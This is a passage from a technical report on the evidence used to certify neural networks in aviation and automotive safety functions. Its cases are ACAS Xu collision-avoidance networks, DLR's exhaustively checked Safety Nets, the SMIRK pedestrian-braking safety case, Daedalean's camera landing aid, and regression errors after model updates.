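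Neuron coverage is unlikely to reveal that a detector mistakes a printed figure for a person, because both probably activate much the same neurons. A generalisation bound for a network of this size is too loose to rule anything out. A robustness test would show that the detector reports the printed figure in both rain and sunshine, so the detector could pass while making the same mistake each time. Formal verification can find every breach of a rule within the range it examines, and Cofer and colleagues used it to find a case where a network failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft. But it needs a rule, and nobody can write one that distinguishes a person from a picture of a person in terms of pixels.

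Ordinary random testing can reveal failures here that nobody anticipated. If one street image in 1,000 shows such an advertisement, a sample of 30,000 contains about 30, and the detector's boxes around them count as false alarms, provided the annotators left the posters unmarked. But the sample can't be relied on to reveal much rarer behaviours. One that is triggered by one image in 50,000 has a 55 per cent chance of never appearing in the test. By contrast, the coverage report on the interlock reveals the maintenance override even if nobody would have used it in a billion hours of flight.

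## What evidence is possible when the correct output is known for every input?

A tester who can run every permitted input and knows the correct output for each will find every error, however rare. No one can test a pedestrian detector this way, but it is possible for some neural networks in aviation because engineers trained them to imitate an existing table or program. That table or program serves as a reference function, which supplies the expected output for any test.

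### A table of scores for avoiding collisions

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems intended to replace the one airliners carry now. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, chooses among five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". It looks up each advisory's score in a table and picks the advisory with the best one. Seven values describe the situation: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

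Engineers calculate the scores by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter. In its basic form, the score of advisory $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the immediate penalty, written as a negative number, and $P$ is the probability that the encounter moves from $s$ to $s'$ in the next step. The last term assumes that the system will also choose the best advisory at that step.

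Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near-collision and 1 point for an instruction to turn (both figures are invented). One step before the aircraft pass each other, the chance of a near-collision is 0.002 if the drone flies straight and 0.0002 if it turns. Flying straight scores −2 and turning scores −1.2, so the system tells the drone to turn. If both chances were a quarter as large, flying straight would score −0.5 and turning −1.05, and the system would give no instruction. The table therefore depends on penalties and probabilities that people chose.

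### From gigabytes to megabytes

The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a version that engineers had already reduced by a factor of 180. It still held 600 million scores for 120 million situations. Modern hardware could store it, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the goal was a replacement under 120 MB that would run on the old ones.

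| Representation | Size | Situations where the best advisory differs from the thinned table's |
|---|---|---|
| Thinned table | Over 2 GB | None |
| Decision trees | Up to 100 MB | Over 6% |
| One neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.02% |

Two per cent of 120 million is still about 2.4 million situations. The loss function had a large effect on how often the network's advisories matched the table's. With an ordinary squared-error loss, which doesn't protect the ranking of nearly equal scores, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent by increasing the penalty for errors that lower the best advisory's score or raise the others.

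The single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Forty-five small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, replaced it and ran slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table. If every encounter counts equally, that is 1,451 near-collisions compared with 1,472, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The networks also reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

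### Proofs of selected properties

Simulations cover only a sample of encounters, so in *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried to prove ten properties of the 45 networks. They checked some properties on nearly all the networks and others on just one.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
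| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Failed for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Held for all |
| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With a large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the advisory is "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | Failed |
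| Four other properties, such as a strong right turn when an intruder is near on the left | 1 each | Held |

Checking the first property alone took more than four days of computing. The 35 failures of the second property were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the property was at fault. The failure after a weak left turn was a real discrepancy between a network and the table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

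These properties concern single advisories, whereas avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, combined limits on the networks' outputs with limits on how aircraft can move. They proved that simplified networks were safe throughout an encounter, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed the limits on movement. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, found that the neural network version of the prototype was unsafe and observed that most earlier work had examined the networks' outputs in isolation.

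The networks do not agree with the table everywhere, because compressing the table with a network alone loses information, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*.

### Checking every input

The engineers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) who wrote *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* accept that the network will make errors, and store a correction for each one. They used two simplified open-source systems inspired by early ACAS X prototypes, one that issues turns and one that issues climbs and descents. The method has five steps:

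1. The team lists every permitted combination of input values.
2. It trains the networks on the whole list, with no separate test set. Memorizing examples would be a fault in a pedestrian detector, but here it is the aim.
3. It runs the networks on every input and compares each advisory with the table's.
4. Wherever the two differ, it stores the input and the table's advisory in a list of exceptions.
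5. In flight, the program rounds the measured situation to the nearest listed input and looks for it among the exceptions. It uses the network's answer only if the input isn't there.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 | 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 |
| Inputs in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
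| Exceptions (calculated from the percentages) | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per advisory on a workstation's main processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of exception list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

ACAS X issues one advisory a second, so both systems are easily fast enough. At these speeds, running every input once would take less than a minute for turns and about half an hour for climbs and descents.

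After checking the network on every listed input, the DLR team can state that the corrected system makes no errors on any of them, which is much stronger evidence than a test score or a generalisation bound. This holds however badly the training went, because a poor network only makes the exception list longer. An assessor therefore has little reason to examine the loss function, the random seeds or the training software.

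The assessor needs to examine the program that makes the comparison, because if the program wrongly reports a match, the network's error goes into the aircraft. The sweep's results apply only to the version of the networks that the team ran. Where two outputs are almost equal, different rounding on the aircraft's computer could change the advisory. Repeating the sweep on that computer would remove this doubt, and would take about two days even at a hundredth of the workstation's speed.

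### What the sweep leaves out

The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. In the turning system, the listed angles are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 9,000 feet, that shifts the intruder's calculated position about 700 feet sideways. An earlier Safety Net from 2021 avoided this problem by proving agreement throughout 304,000 continuous regions, but only for one speed for each aircraft and for aircraft that had already lost vertical separation.

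The DLR systems are also much smaller than the real ones. The turning system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots. The DLR team estimates that a similar grid for the full range would have about 1.2 billion inputs per network instead of 53,792. If the networks ran at the same speed, testing all 40 on every input would take about 11 days on one workstation, which is feasible. The memory needed for the networks and their exceptions is harder to predict, and the DLR team warns against treating its figures as an estimate for a certified system.

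Storing only the best advisory has another limitation. Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu allows for sensor errors by weighting the scores for several possible situations by their probabilities and adding them up. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the intruder will pass safely and a 40 per cent chance that it is on a collision course. "Clear of conflict" scores 0 in the first case and −100 in the second, while a turn scores −1 in both. The weighted scores are −40 and −1, so the drone should turn. If only the best advisory for each case were stored, "clear of conflict" would appear more likely to be right. The DLR team showed that discarding the scores makes no difference when the situation matches a listed input exactly, but real sensors don't provide that certainty.

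The sweep can't find faults in the table, because the table defines what counts as correct. The 2018 work shows that such faults exist. The original table too often interrupted a warning with "clear of conflict" before the danger had passed, so the table had to change. In one simulated encounter, following the table led to a near-collision, which a network avoided by advising a turn the other way. The sweep would record the network's advisory as an error and replace it with the table's.

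Even if a network copies a score table perfectly, the table can still rest on a false assumption about the world, as the A320's interlock did at Warsaw. Evidence for the table has to come from simulations, flight tests and a review of the penalties and probabilities behind it. Developers would need this evidence even if they stored the table itself in the aircraft instead of a network.

### Recommended Cruise Level

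Collins Aerospace, an American avionics maker, saved computing time by replacing a computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network. The network is used in its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to pilots. The function is at level D because it only gives advice, and the pilots decide whether to follow it.

Collins chose it as a test case. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, reports a panel at which Kyle Ford of Collins said that the function wasn't a new capability and that the aim was to try out the route to certification. The company worked with the FAA for more than a year. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, it began by submitting a white paper with three kinds of information:

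- the network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain;
- the training data, with an account of how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training process;
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements, including those for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which sets out how this evidence can satisfy the airworthiness rules. They recorded it in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The FAA uses issue papers to settle questions that existing guidance doesn't cover. This one applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the kinds of evidence the FAA accepted but don't give the number of tests or the permitted error.

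The FAA did not let Collins apply less assurance rigour to the network on the grounds that it was only one component of a larger program. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to the FAA's caution in holding networks to the same safety standards as equivalent conventional software until there is more experience with machine learning. This seems right for a first case, because meeting a reduced standard would have shown little about whether a network can meet the normal one. The burden on the company was also modest at level D.

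An agreed means of compliance does not mean the product is approved, and there seems to have been no announcement that Recommended Cruise Level has won approval or entered service. AIN's *Collins Maps Automation Push for Flight Deck, ATC* (July 2026) reported that automated checklists and transcribed clearances were the leading items in Collins's near-term work.

Testing every input may be impractical for a function like this, because the reference algorithm is slow, which is why it is being replaced. Suppose the algorithm has six inputs with 50 possible values each and takes one second per answer (invented figures). Calculating all 15.6 billion answers would take nearly 500 years on one computer. Testers could instead run 300,000 random inputs in three and a half days. If every answer were within the permitted error, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the failure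 rate. This bound is only statistical, but the algorithm provides the expected answers without annotators, and the team can generate a new test set whenever it changes the network.

For simple systems, Cofer also suggests rounding each input to one in the training data, so that the network never receives an unfamiliar one.

### Why learn a function that is already specified?

One can reasonably object that machine learning should not be used in a safety function whose exact behaviour engineers can write down. The table and the cruise algorithm already give the intended outputs, so a network adds approximation errors and requires extra evidence without adding any capability. Cofer agrees that such functions don't need machine learning and says that engineers use it to save memory or computing time.

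But a specification also removes most of the difficulties that make a pedestrian detector hard to certify. Each test has an expected output, so it can pass or fail, within a tolerance if the output is a number. Any deviation from the reference is unintended behaviour, so testers don't have to imagine it in advance, and testing every listed input finds every deviation among them. Banning machine learning wherever a specification exists would therefore exclude the cases with the strongest evidence.

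It is doubtful that the DLR systems save memory. They keep only the best advisory for each input, so the obvious alternative is a plain list of advisories in a fixed order, with one byte per input. That list would take 2.1 MiB for turns and 34.8 MiB for climbs and descents, while the Safety Nets take 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB. The DLR team instead compares its systems with a 4 GiB table for the full ACAS X, which covers far more situations and stores scores as well as advisories. The team estimates that more compact storage would shrink the larger Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the corresponding plain list to 17.4 MiB. The plain list also needs no training and contains no errors to correct.

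The 2018 networks saved far more memory and kept the scores that ACAS Xu needs to handle uncertain sensors. However, they disagreed with the table in 2 per cent of situations, and a list of corrected advisories would not repair the scores. So far, the exact method has saved no memory over a plain list on these small systems. That could change for a larger system, because a list of advisories grows with every added input, while a network grows only if the pattern becomes more complicated.

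For Recommended Cruise Level, the network's advantage is speed, which a stored list could also provide if there were few enough inputs. A developer who proposes a network for a specified function should therefore compare it with the best conventional compression as well as with the original table or algorithm.

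## What evidence has been assembled when no complete specification exists?

A team building a pedestrian detector can't check every input as the DLR engineers did, so it has to argue from partial evidence. Companies rarely publish such arguments, but two perception projects have released enough for outsiders to follow theirs from requirements to conclusion. One is SMIRK, a Swedish emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The other is a camera-based landing aid that the Swiss company Daedalean built and tested in flight with the FAA.

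### The six stages of AMLAS

SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages. A team returns to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem.

| Stage | What the team does | Main results |
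|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which system safety requirements the component must meet | Requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into checkable requirements on the model and validates them | Performance and robustness requirements |
| 3. Data | Writes data requirements and gathers data to meet them | Development, internal test and verification data |
| 4. Learning | Trains models and tests them on the internal test data | The model and a log of design decisions |
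| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model on data that played no part in its development | Verification results |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the component inside the whole system | Integration results and a log of known errors |

At the end of each AMLAS stage, the team fills in a template for an argument. The first template's top claim is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. Narrower claims support it, and evidence such as a test report supports those claims. Of the 34 artifacts AMLAS prescribes, 12 are the templates and the finished arguments, and the other 22 are items such as requirements, datasets, logs and the model.

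The method covers only the learned component, and mainly supervised learning that ends before release. It takes the system's safety requirements as given, including how much risk is acceptable, and records the assumption that other engineers specified them correctly. A false assumption like the one at Warsaw would therefore go undetected through all six stages.

### SMIRK's requirements and data

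Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe how the SMIRK braking system works. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data. Simple rules then reject physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

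The system requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. If the system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian could die, but the driver can still brake. Unnecessary braking, which the team calls ghost braking, can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The team turned the "if" into a requirement to identify pedestrians and the "only if" into a requirement to reject input that doesn't resemble the training data. Under these two, the team set six performance requirements with numerical limits and four robustness requirements, for example that the detector must work whatever the pedestrian's size or appearance.

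The operational design domain is deliberately small. It covers single-lane country roads between green fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h and without other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing or moving upright in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

There are twenty data requirements, grouped under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, the data must include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and each bounding box may be at most 10 per cent larger than the smallest box that would fit. To meet the requirements, the team used scripts to run 4,928 simulated scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones, which produced 185 gigabytes of data. The eight human figures and five shapes came from the simulator's catalogue, and the team split the data so that no figure appears in more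 than one set.

| Dataset | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test (139,526 images) | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification (208,884 images) | Woman in business clothes, child, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

The detector is YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf network with about 7.5 million weights. The team trained it from scratch with the default loss function. Engineers from a different company, who had not helped develop the model, ran the verification.

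### SMIRK's results

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

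These are the results on the verification data. The highest possible score in the first row is 96.3 per cent, because nearly 4 per cent of the images contain no pedestrian. The system met the other two performance requirements. No position error exceeded 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds, against a limit of 100.

The last row of Borg and colleagues' results table shows that the complete component fails one of its requirements, although they conclude that it meets them all. Their specification requires 99 per cent of five-image sequences to have no more than one miss, so at most 1 per cent may fail. The table uses a limit of 3 per cent, without explanation. The component fails on 2.3 per cent of sequences, which is within the table's limit but above the one in the specification.

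The anomaly detector causes that failure. It removes 307 false detections within 80 metres but also discards 2,762 correct ones, about nine for every false one removed. All 2,762 were within 50 metres of the car, where braking is most urgent. Without the detector, however, the component exceeds the limit on false detections.

The breakdown by type of pedestrian explains most of this. Misses rose by 13 for women, 203 for children and 2,546 for men. The only man in the verification data is the road worker, and nobody dressed like him appears in the development data. The team's log of known errors covers half-hidden pedestrians, distant children and the anomaly detector's poor performance at very close range, but not the road worker. In use, the effect could be worse than the image counts suggest. Once the anomaly detector rejects an object, that object stays rejected whatever the later images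 contain, so one wrong rejection could leave the driver to brake without the system's help.

The detector also often missed pedestrians at the edge of the image. On its own, it missed 165 of 1,031 such pedestrians, or 16 per cent, and adding the anomaly detector raised the miss rate to 22 per cent. The overall limit of 7 per cent does not reveal this problem because few images show a pedestrian entering or leaving the view.

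The team then tested the whole system in the simulator. They chose 25 of the 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position and speed to give pairwise coverage, and added 13 scenarios with shapes. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and did not brake for any of the shapes. It also passed repeats of these tests with random changes of up to 10 per cent.

Two of the 25 scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before it hit them. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. The short distance doesn't fully explain this, since the two would have taken about a second to meet, and a second of hard braking normally slows a car by about 8 metres per second. Both scenarios count as passes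 because the test requires only that the car start braking. Four of the 25 scenarios involved the road worker, too few to reveal a fault that affects about 4 per cent of the images of him.

### Landing by camera

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) reports on a year's work by Daedalean and the FAA on a system that guides small aircraft towards a runway from 2 nautical miles away to 0.3. One network finds the runway in the camera image, and a second calculates six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the angle between its sides. Ordinary software works out the aircraft's position from these numbers and the runway's width, which it takes from a database. A filter then smooths the result over time.

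The operating limits include daylight, visibility of at least 4 kilometres, the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon, and a hard runway with visible markings. The developers followed the W-shaped process, which adds steps for data and training to the V-model.

Daedalean filmed at 14 airports in Europe and the United States, obtained more than 200,000 labelled images, and added over 30,000 synthetic ones. Labelling alone would take some 1,100 hours at about 20 seconds an image. The development team checked a random sample of each batch of labels and could only accept or reject the whole batch, since correcting only the errors in the sample would leave those in the rest of the batch.

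The measures are the median error, the value that 95 per cent of errors fall below, and a check on the network's estimate of its uncertainty. If that estimate is right, about 68 per cent of errors should fall within one standard deviation. The following figures, from one stage of training, are for the position of the runway's near end in the image.

| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95% of errors below (pixels) | Errors within one standard deviation |
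|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training flights | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Approaches left out of training, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Approaches left out of training, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways left out of training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

On new runways the median error is about ten times as large, and the network is also far too confident. The overconfidence may be the more serious problem, because the system uses the estimated uncertainty to decide whether to give guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network memorized some aspects of the training runways and needs data from more runways, a simpler structure or more varied training images.

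### The flight tests

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna flew 18 approaches in Florida with FAA staff on board. On the first, at a runway the network had been trained on, the system engaged at 1.9 nautical miles and mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the path that GPS indicated. It lost track of the runway for a few seconds during sharp turns because the test computer could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds.

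The unfamiliar airport, Vero Beach, has parallel runways. The system worked on two of four approaches to one of them. On the other two, the neighbouring runway came into view first, and the system never settled on the right one. Its estimated uncertainty was high, so it gave no guidance, which is a safe way to fail when a pilot is flying. It worked on all three approaches to the other runway, despite glare from a low sun, although it slightly underestimated the distance because the database had the wrong runway width. Between airports it briefly misidentified a river with two bridges as a runway. The FAA's pilots noted that in the evening they could see a runway that the system didn't detect, although the last landing was in light well below the system's operating limits.

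AVweb (2022), which carried Daedalean's announcement of the report, credited the system with robust performance on trained and untrained runways. That is a fair description of most of the 18 approaches, but 18 are too few to support such a general conclusion. Even 18 successes in a row would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 15 per cent. The GPS reference was uncertain by about 10 metres. The check for unfamiliar images was switched off because the developers hadn't finished it, so the flights provide no evidence about this check, which is one of the system's main safeguards.

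### The landing aid and DO-178C

Balduzzi and colleagues went through the ten groups of DO-178C objectives and listed what a learned component would add to each.

| DO-178C activity | Added for a neural network |
|---|---|
| Planning | A plan for certifying the learned parts, a data management plan, standards for network designs |
| Development | Data requirements, training and validation sets, the design of the network and its training, the weights |
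| Review of high-level requirements | Nothing |
| Review of the software design | Reviews of the network and the data, a report on how well the data cover the requirements |
| Review of code and integration | An analysis of the network's performance |
| Testing | A separate test set, run on the training computer and then on the target computer |
| Check of the testing itself | A review of the test set and its coverage |
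| Configuration management, quality assurance, contact with the authority | Nothing |

The project falls short of its own table on testing. It had no test set, because the system was still being designed and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. The developers used validation images instead, although they had already used those images to help choose the model. They also judge that their data don't fully cover the operating limits. For example, the data include few steep approaches from far off to one side, because these are dangerous to fly.

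In the hazard analysis, wrong guidance that the system doesn't flag is a major failure when a pilot is watching, which puts the function at level C. If the aircraft lands itself, the same error could make it fly into the ground, so the function moves to level A.

### Where the requirements stop

SMIRK's requirements are detailed enough to specify percentages per image, but they don't define a pedestrian. The simulator's catalogue of pedestrian figures provides that definition, so the team has something close to a reference function only inside the simulator.

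The "only if" half of the system requirement also changes meaning as it is refined into lower-level requirements, with "not a pedestrian" becoming "does not resemble the training data". The road worker is a pedestrian who doesn't resemble the training data, while a life-size figure on a bus advertisement isn't a pedestrian but might resemble the data very well. The anomaly detector therefore rejected the road worker partly because of a fault in the requirement.

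A runway is easier to specify. Regulations standardise its markings, and the six numbers follow from geometry once the aircraft's position is known. Specifying which images the network must handle is harder. Daedalean did this partly with measurable properties, requiring the network to identify runways in images with, for example, a brightness between 30 and 140 and a contrast between 25 and 95. A short program can check these limits, but an image can meet them and show a river with two bridges instead of a runway.

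None of the sample requirements limits the error in the six numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues name the quantities that have targets in the system requirements, such as false runways per flight hour, but don't give the target values. The median error on new runways is 17 pixels, but an outside reader can't tell whether that is acceptable. For SMIRK, a reader can at least compare each result with a limit.

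### What the data have to carry

Both projects use data in place of the missing definition, and both teams learned most from examples unlike those in training. SMIRK's whole dataset is 12.5 per cent children, 50 per cent men and 37.5 per cent women, which roughly matches pedestrian deaths in Sweden, with extra women to counter bias. But because the team split the data by figure, the network trained on two men, one woman and no children. The split makes the verification a better test of new figures, but it leaves the training set without most of the people in the operational design domain.

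The examples of things that aren't pedestrians are even weaker. A simulated scene contains only what a script puts there, so all the evidence that the system avoids ghost braking comes from five shapes on an otherwise empty road. Borg and colleagues name this as one of their main lessons and leave open how to write data requirements for such examples. Daedalean's cameras recorded whatever was on the ground, but its data had to cover the variety of the world's runways, and 14 airports were too few for that.

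### What the teams traced

A matrix links SMIRK's requirements on the model to its data requirements. It shows, for example, that the requirement on position error depends on the accuracy of the bounding boxes. The project's public repository records each change to its documents and code. The team largely removed the record of who had contributed what because the industrial partners feared liability, and it accepts that this weakens the work.

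Daedalean traced the history of its files instead. It permanently stores each flight recording, batch of labels, dataset and model with a hash of its contents and the hashes of the files it came from. An engineer can trace the model on the aircraft back to the original flights. This is stronger evidence of origin than SMIRK's matrix, but it doesn't connect an image to the requirement it was collected to meet.

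Neither chain extends to the network's weights. The closest either project came was an experiment in which Daedalean blurred parts of the image and measured how much the calculated position changed. Blurring the runway nearly always changed the position more than blurring everything around it, which suggests that the network relies on the runway, as it should. The tests also identified a few stretches of the approaches for further study. Pilots can check the position more simply, because the display draws the calculated runway outline over the camera image. If the outline fits the runway and the database is correct, the position must be about right, however the network calculated it.

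### Which steps rest on judgement

SMIRK's target of 93 per cent comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked that the model could reach it and that the system then worked in the simulator, but didn't derive the figure from an acceptable number of deaths, whereas Pai derived his from an acceptable rate of failures. The four-second threshold comes from an earlier research system, and the team confirmed it by calculating braking distances. The evidence that the requirements are valid comes from formal inspections by colleagues in the project. The team justified the trade between ghost braking and missed pedestrians by arguing that the driver can make up for a miss, but nobody calculated how many misses this justifies.

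For the landing aid, people relied on judgement mostly at the end. FAA staff looked at whether the outlines fitted and whether the guidance seemed reasonable, and the developers concluded that the system "performed well". Neither group used a published pass mark.

Critics of safety cases, including Nancy Leveson of MIT in 2011, have long warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to believe it. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft and its crew of 14 found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. SMIRK's main defence against this bias is that its developers published the requirements, data, code and results for others to challenge. An outsider can find the mismatch between 1 and 3 per cent only because both numbers are public.

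Willers and colleagues objected more narrowly in 2020 that accuracy figures can't establish safety and that nobody knows how to decide when a safety case has dealt with a concern well enough. Borg and colleagues answer the first point by citing their tests of the whole system, but they don't really answer the second. They respond to the criticism that a simulated country road is too simple by saying that their industrial partners found the work relevant and that even this domain required a large safety case. They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car and the work on data and deployment to change the most. They are probably right, and the simulator helped them most in those two stages.

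### AMLAS beyond supervised learning

Later work has applied York's method to systems it wasn't primarily written for. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts all six stages to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions instead of from labelled examples. Its running example is a vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend as little time as possible in unsafe zones.

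*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and language and produce driving actions. It also lists safety cases for the part of Baidu's open-source Apollo software that predicts how other road users will move, and for the learned controllers of Quanser's autonomous vehicles. Much of this research aims to make arguments reusable, which saves new projects effort. But the parts of SMIRK's case that need the most scrutiny, such as the 93 per cent figure and the road worker, are specific to SMIRK. A model that goes straight from images to steering may have no separate pedestrian detector to set a limit for, so its developers would have to base their requirements on how the car behaves.

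## What must be redone when the data or the model changes?

Suppose engineers lower the interlock's threshold from 6,300 kg to 5,000 kg per strut. They follow the traces from LLR-7.2 to one function and its tests, and edit two numbers. They then rewrite the boundary tests and rerun them along with the tests of HLR-7. Existing evidence remains valid for functions that have no link to LLR-7.2 and don't depend on its output. The parts of a safety case can be sorted in a similar way. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method that starts from a changed design and marks each affected part of the argument "reuse", "recheck" or "revise".

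Suppose a car maker finds that its pedestrian detector is weak in fog, adds 5,000 foggy images to the training set and retrains the detector. The car maker can't tell from the project's records whether the retraining changed the detector's behavior only in fog.

A simple detector might report a pedestrian whenever an object's contrast with the background exceeds a threshold set by training. On clear days, pedestrians have a contrast of at least 40 and lamp posts have 22 to 30, so training might set the threshold at 35. Fog reduces the pedestrians' contrast to between 20 and 30. Detecting them all requires retraining to a threshold below 20, but the detector then reports lamp posts as pedestrians on clear days. A programmer would have added a separate threshold for fog and left the original unchanged. A large network can also learn to treat fog differently, but it uses the same weights in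 every condition, so its outputs in other conditions are not guaranteed to stay the same.

In 2015, David Sculley and colleagues at Google named this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They applied the name to changes in settings and data selection methods as well as in inputs. Even a new random seed is enough to change a model's predictions. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their initial weights. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of the test images, but they differed on 10.4 per cent.

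### Better on average, newly wrong in places

Suppose an update raises a detector's accuracy from 95 to 96 per cent on 10,000 cases. The number of errors falls from 500 to 400, which could happen like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 |

The update corrected 250 errors and introduced 150 new ones, which researchers call negative flips. The old version might have made 20 errors in 500 cases from rainy nights. If the update corrected none of those and all 150 new errors were also among the 500 cases, the error rate on rainy nights would rise from 4 to 34 per cent even though the overall score improved.

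Experiments have produced similar patterns. In the table below, the results for photographs come from Yan and colleagues, and those for text from *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023). The last column is derived from the others.

| Update | Error rate before and after | Newly wrong | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: twice as many training images | 28.6% → 23.7% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
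| Requests to a voice assistant: 1,000 → 1,500 training examples | 18.2% → 16.6% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Banking questions: 700 → 1,000 | 17.2% → 13.8% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| News articles: 120 → 300 | 15.0% → 12.0% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Photographs: 500 new classes, tested on the original 500 | 19.3% → 23.7% | 8.1% | 3.7% |

For the voice assistant, new failures cancelled two-thirds of the repairs. The last row is a reason for caution if a team wants to add cyclists and scooters to a pedestrian detector. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) relates such failures to smaller margins. When the correct answer's score is closer to the scores of the alternatives, a slight change in the model is enough to put a wrong answer first.

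Developers can reduce the number of new failures. Schumann and colleagues continued training from the old weights instead of starting afresh, then mixed the old and new weights:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ keeps the model closer to the old version. On the voice-assistant requests, this cut new failures from 3.3 to 1.4 per cent at the same accuracy. Yan and colleagues instead penalised the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, most heavily on examples the old one got right. With twice as many training images, the best version of this method cut new failures from 4.0 to 2.9 per cent but raised the error rate by about as much, from 23.7 to 24.8 per cent.

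A missed pedestrian adds the same amount to the expected number of accidents whether or not the previous version would have detected them. New misses still matter in their own right, because drivers learn where a system works and relax there, and because engineers may have tuned the tracker or the braking rules to the old version's mistakes. New failures also show which parts of the old safety evidence no longer apply.

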